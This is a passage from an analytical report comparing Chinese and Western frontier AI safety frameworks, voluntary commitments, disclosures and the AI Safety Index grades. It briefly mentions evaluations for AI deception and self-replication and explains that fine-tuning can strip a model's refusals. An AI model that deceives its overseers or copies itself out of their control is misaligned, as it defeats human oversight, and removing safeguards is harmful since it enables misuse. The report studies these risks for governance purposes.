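| Who decides | Any developer that adopts it | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal governance bodies |

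The Shanghai framework has the widest scope. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, three months before Shanghai AI Lab put most models in the yellow zone for it. None of the three companies had a threshold for AI agents that commit fraud together. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) defends covering only selected risks in such frameworks. The lab's failure to give collusion a zone illustrates a drawback of wide scope, since some risks don't fit a threshold on a single model.

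The yellow line is less unusual, since Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests that should alert the company before a model reaches a dangerous level. The lab stands out because it published numerical limits for cyber offence and applied them to its competitors' models. The Western companies mostly described their thresholds in words, as things a model could help somebody do, and tested their own models against them. These descriptions are closer to the actual danger, but harder for outsiders to check.

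The red zone resembles Anthropic's 2025 pause, but the framework allows a developer to suspend development "and/or" deployment. A company could therefore keep a dangerous model off the market and continue to train it, whereas the Seoul promise to stop covers both development and deployment.

The largest difference is that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a guideline mainly for others, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote rules for themselves. Critics could hold those three companies to their rules, even though the companies were free to change them.

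The companies have used that freedom. Anthropic's policy has centred on safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and external review since it gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. Google DeepMind now runs early-warning tests, applies mitigations and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At its critical levels, it uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By including the last two, OpenAI has moved closer to the range of risks that the Shanghai framework covered in 2025.

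### Jack Clark and the case for convergence

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the technical report in his newsletter, Import AI. He said that Chinese and Western researchers seemed to have similar concerns and results despite their different political systems and cultures. An essay in AI Frontiers cites his view that the tests were converging with American and British ones in the risks they cover and the methods they use. It adds that the lab used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, but still describes Chinese work on risk evaluation as far less developed.

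Clark is right about the tests, but the similar results are weak evidence of independent agreement. The lab borrowed several of its benchmarks and part of its analysis of biological threats from Western researchers, and ten of its 18 models were Western. Anyone who ran the same tests on the same models should get roughly the same results. The choice of tests is more informative, because a state-backed Chinese laboratory chose to look for deception and self-replication, which the government's content tests do not cover.

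China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the wider belief that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging, and cites the AIIA commitments as an example of imagined convergence. This is compatible with a narrow version of Clark's claim. The lab's researchers test for many of the same severe risks as their Western counterparts, but the companies' joint commitments set no threshold for any of those risks.

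Zhou Bowen could narrow that gap as chair of the AI safety working group of TC260, the national standards committee. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of his deputies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting.

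## What the companies disclosed and published

Early in 2025, CAICT asked the companies that had signed the AIIA commitments to report by 15 March on how they were carrying them out. It asked how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT planned to compile best practices for the industry. The material CAICT published that summer was much less specific than the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks it had cited as examples.

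### The 43 practices

CAICT and the AIIA launched a website about the commitments in July 2025. By CAICT's count, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing, and the website lists their answers in condensed form as 43 practices. These cover topics such as safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, with little detail about any individual company. Readers can learn that companies set risk baselines, for example, but not whether any of those baselines covers biological weapons.

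The website also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. That brought the total to 22, a figure CAICT also gave in January 2026. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot and StepFun had still not signed. If all 18 companies that disclosed practices were signatories, four signatories disclosed nothing, but CAICT did not name them in its 2026 report.

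That report does name some Chinese companies as examples of good practice. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks. Alibaba has compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it. This work is useful, and much of it fits the commitments on data and infrastructure. On frontier risks, though, CAICT's example of a company with clear criteria is OpenAI, and its examples of testing for deceptive behaviour all come from Western organisations, including Anthropic and Apollo Research. CAICT had good reason to use Chinese examples, so it may not have known of any good ones.

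There is also little sign that anyone independent checked the disclosures. CAICT proposes sandbox trials and work with third parties as future ways to verify them. American companies have a similar problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies should disclose how they keep their public promises, in a form that others can verify.

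### The dispute over DeepSeek

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the revised commitments of July. A reader objected that this "second round" was only a plan for future work, so no company could have signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first set.

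Elmgren, Singer and Guest describe DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the signatories of the revised commitments. CAICT's release doesn't seem to support this, since it lists no companies as signatories. They may have had other grounds for the claim, such as which companies took part in the launch.

The revised commitments are more than a work plan, since their preamble calls them a code of conduct. CAICT's 2026 report doesn't settle whether DeepSeek disclosed its practices. There were 22 signatories and 18 companies disclosed theirs, so DeepSeek was probably among them, but this inference rests only on those numbers. The report mentions DeepSeek's models only where other people run them. For example, it warns that Ollama, a program for running models privately, left DeepSeek installations open to anyone on the internet by default. DeepSeek signed the original commitments, and these documents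 neither suggest that it withdrew nor show what it did to keep them.

### Company frameworks and risk evaluations

No Chinese company had clearly published a full frontier safety framework of its own by the end of 2025. Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI therefore broke their Seoul commitment to publish one by February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to have much chance of meeting that deadline, but all three companies still had no published framework nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025).

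Z.AI is the only doubtful case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the non-profit's ranking of AI companies, lists Z.AI's framework as published and partly implemented. But the main report on that ranking, *AI Safety Index* (2025), advises Z.AI to publish its full framework, with clear risk areas, safeguards and decision-making processes. Most likely, Z.AI had an internal framework, or had released part of one, and described it in its answers to the institute's survey. That would also explain Z.AI's absence from METR's list, which includes only published policies.

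The company was more open in other ways. It allowed outside evaluators to publish their safety results without censorship, and it said it was willing to defer to external authorities in an emergency. It also told the institute that it was working on a plan for existential risk, but none of these steps made clear to outsiders which test result would stop a release.

DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they had not promised to publish a framework. The institute recommended that both start with a basic framework, model evaluations and system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

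DeepSeek did discuss risk in its peer-reviewed *Nature* paper on the R1 model, published in September 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Concordia AI and Z.AI, cites the paper to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's refusals, and that further training can weaken its protections. DeepSeek's employees also became more outspoken about frontier risks in 2025, and the company contributed to standards on them. These steps show that DeepSeek recognised the risks, but not that it had decided in advance how to respond. It was more specific about ordinary security, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a privacy policy under which the company uses IP addresses to detect unusual logins.

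Alibaba helped write binding national standards for watermarking AI-generated content, which have little to do with weapons or loss of control. Tencent was not in the institute's ranking. In its 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent for its help and describes several of Tencent's security tools, but mentions no tests of Tencent's models for severe risks. These companies may run such tests privately. Among the public results, Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 tests of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were much closer to what a frontier safety framework requires.

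### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute released two editions of its AI Safety Index in 2025. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* covered seven companies, including Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The winter edition added Alibaba Cloud and used 35 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 8 November and sent each company a survey. Eight outside experts then graded the companies in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth zero.

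| Winter 2025 | Z.AI | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) | D (1.10) | C+ (2.67) |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D | B |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | D+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | D | D+ | D | B- |
| Information sharing | C- | C- | D+ | D- | A- |

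The widest gap separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the other companies. The Chinese companies scored about as badly as Meta and xAI, and the differences within that group are too small to mean much because each expert chose their own weights. The exception is safety frameworks, where DeepSeek and Alibaba got an F, while Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, got a D+.

The index has limitations when applied to Chinese companies. Part of the information-sharing grade depends on voluntary schemes, including the Seoul commitments, the EU code of practice and a G7 reporting process. China isn't in the G7, and the AIIA commitments aren't on the institute's list of schemes. Answering the institute's own survey also counts towards the grade. The experts could see only public evidence and survey answers, so they would have missed anything a company showed only to Chinese regulators.

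The institute accepts part of this criticism. Its reviewers praised China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, as well as its voluntary technical standards. They thought these gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have helped themselves by answering the winter survey, as Z.AI (Zhipu AI) did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that non-Chinese companies have also failed to respond. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer the summer survey, which Zhipu AI did answer.

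These objections explain some of the low grades, but not the two Fs for safety frameworks. China's registration tests deal mostly with content, so the experts would probably have learned little about weapons or loss of control even with full access to them. The panel also had knowledge of China, since it included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the leaders listed on CnAISDA's website.

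### Uptake in China and the West

By METR's count in December 2025, 12 of the 17 Seoul signatories from outside China had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Three companies are too few to prove much, but the large Chinese developers that had not signed at Seoul had not published frameworks either. The practice had already spread beyond the West. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 framework from the South Korean company Naver.

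Five non-Chinese signatories had also broken their promise. Publishing a framework is a minimal requirement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the twelve published frameworks low scores against 65 criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many commitments were so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to judge later whether it had kept its word.

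The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar problems in individual frameworks. They thought Meta set the trigger for safeguards too high. xAI had numerical thresholds but didn't specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards. Anthropic had the best grade in every area, but its latest round of risk assessment left out a human uplift trial, which tests how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Critics could find some of these faults because these companies had published detailed frameworks, whereas critics had no such document from MiniMax or 01.AI.

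Until 2025, publishing a framework mostly gave a company's critics more to criticize. New rules in Europe and California changed that. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. CAICT describes the act as a weakened version of a failed bill, and notes that the European Commission was already proposing to ease and delay parts of the AI Act.

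Even so, a large developer with customers in both places now needed a framework, as did its main competitors, so publishing one had fewer downsides than before. The rules may also have encouraged vague wording, because a specific promise is easier to break and a regulator can now look into it.

Chinese companies had less reason to respond. California's duty to publish applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large training runs, which probably excluded start-ups such as Z.AI and MiniMax. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its models there. Tse and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models must still evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, even if they release the weights. The Future of Life Institute suggested that Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba consider signing the code. But companies that made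 most of their money in China faced no equivalent duty there.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework of 2026

DeepSeek and Alibaba remained hard to assess in 2026. Neither answered the survey for the July edition of the index, nor did xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Z.AI went further in August by releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of concerns about dual use, the potential for the same abilities to serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.AI gave wider access through its own servers. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

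Later that year, Concordia AI and Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It is a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, released in July, and adopts the same red and yellow lines. Tse and colleagues wrote it because many safeguards in version 2.0 assume the developer still controls the model, which is no longer true once people download the weights.

The authors therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after retraining it, rather than how it behaves on release. For example, a company whose model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon could not pass the test by showing that the model refuses such requests. It would have to remove the refusals itself and see how much help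 the model then gives.

This is a sensible standard because a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and a skilled team can then share the altered model with people who couldn't have made it themselves. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data safer, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

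The thresholds are much less precise. The authors suggest weighing a model's abilities, its potential misusers and the settings in which it could run against society's capacity to withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the risk exceeds that capacity. They give no numbers for this threshold or for how much lower it should be for open-weight models. It is also unclear which society they mean. A model that anyone can download becomes available in well-prepared and badly prepared countries at the same time, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared.

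The paper keeps the Shanghai framework's three zones but ties them to the release of the weights. In the green zone, the developer can release the weights in full if even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it restricts access to vetted researchers, releases the model in stages, or keeps it on its own servers while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If the developer finds after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask others for help, such as the platforms that host copies.

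Another weakness is that Tse and colleagues recommend only lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones, on the grounds that such models add little to the existing danger. Chinese open-weight models usually trail the best closed models, so whether they would get only the lighter checks depends on what "well behind" means, which the paper doesn't define. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically.

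Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, but publishing the framework doesn't commit the company to following it. The text makes recommendations to developers in general. It contains no promise that Z.AI will apply them to its own models and doesn't identify who at the company would decide which zone a model belongs in, so it doesn't fulfil Z.AI's Seoul commitment to set its own thresholds. The release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of what Z.AI is prepared to do, but the authors don't report what test result would have led the company to keep the weights private.
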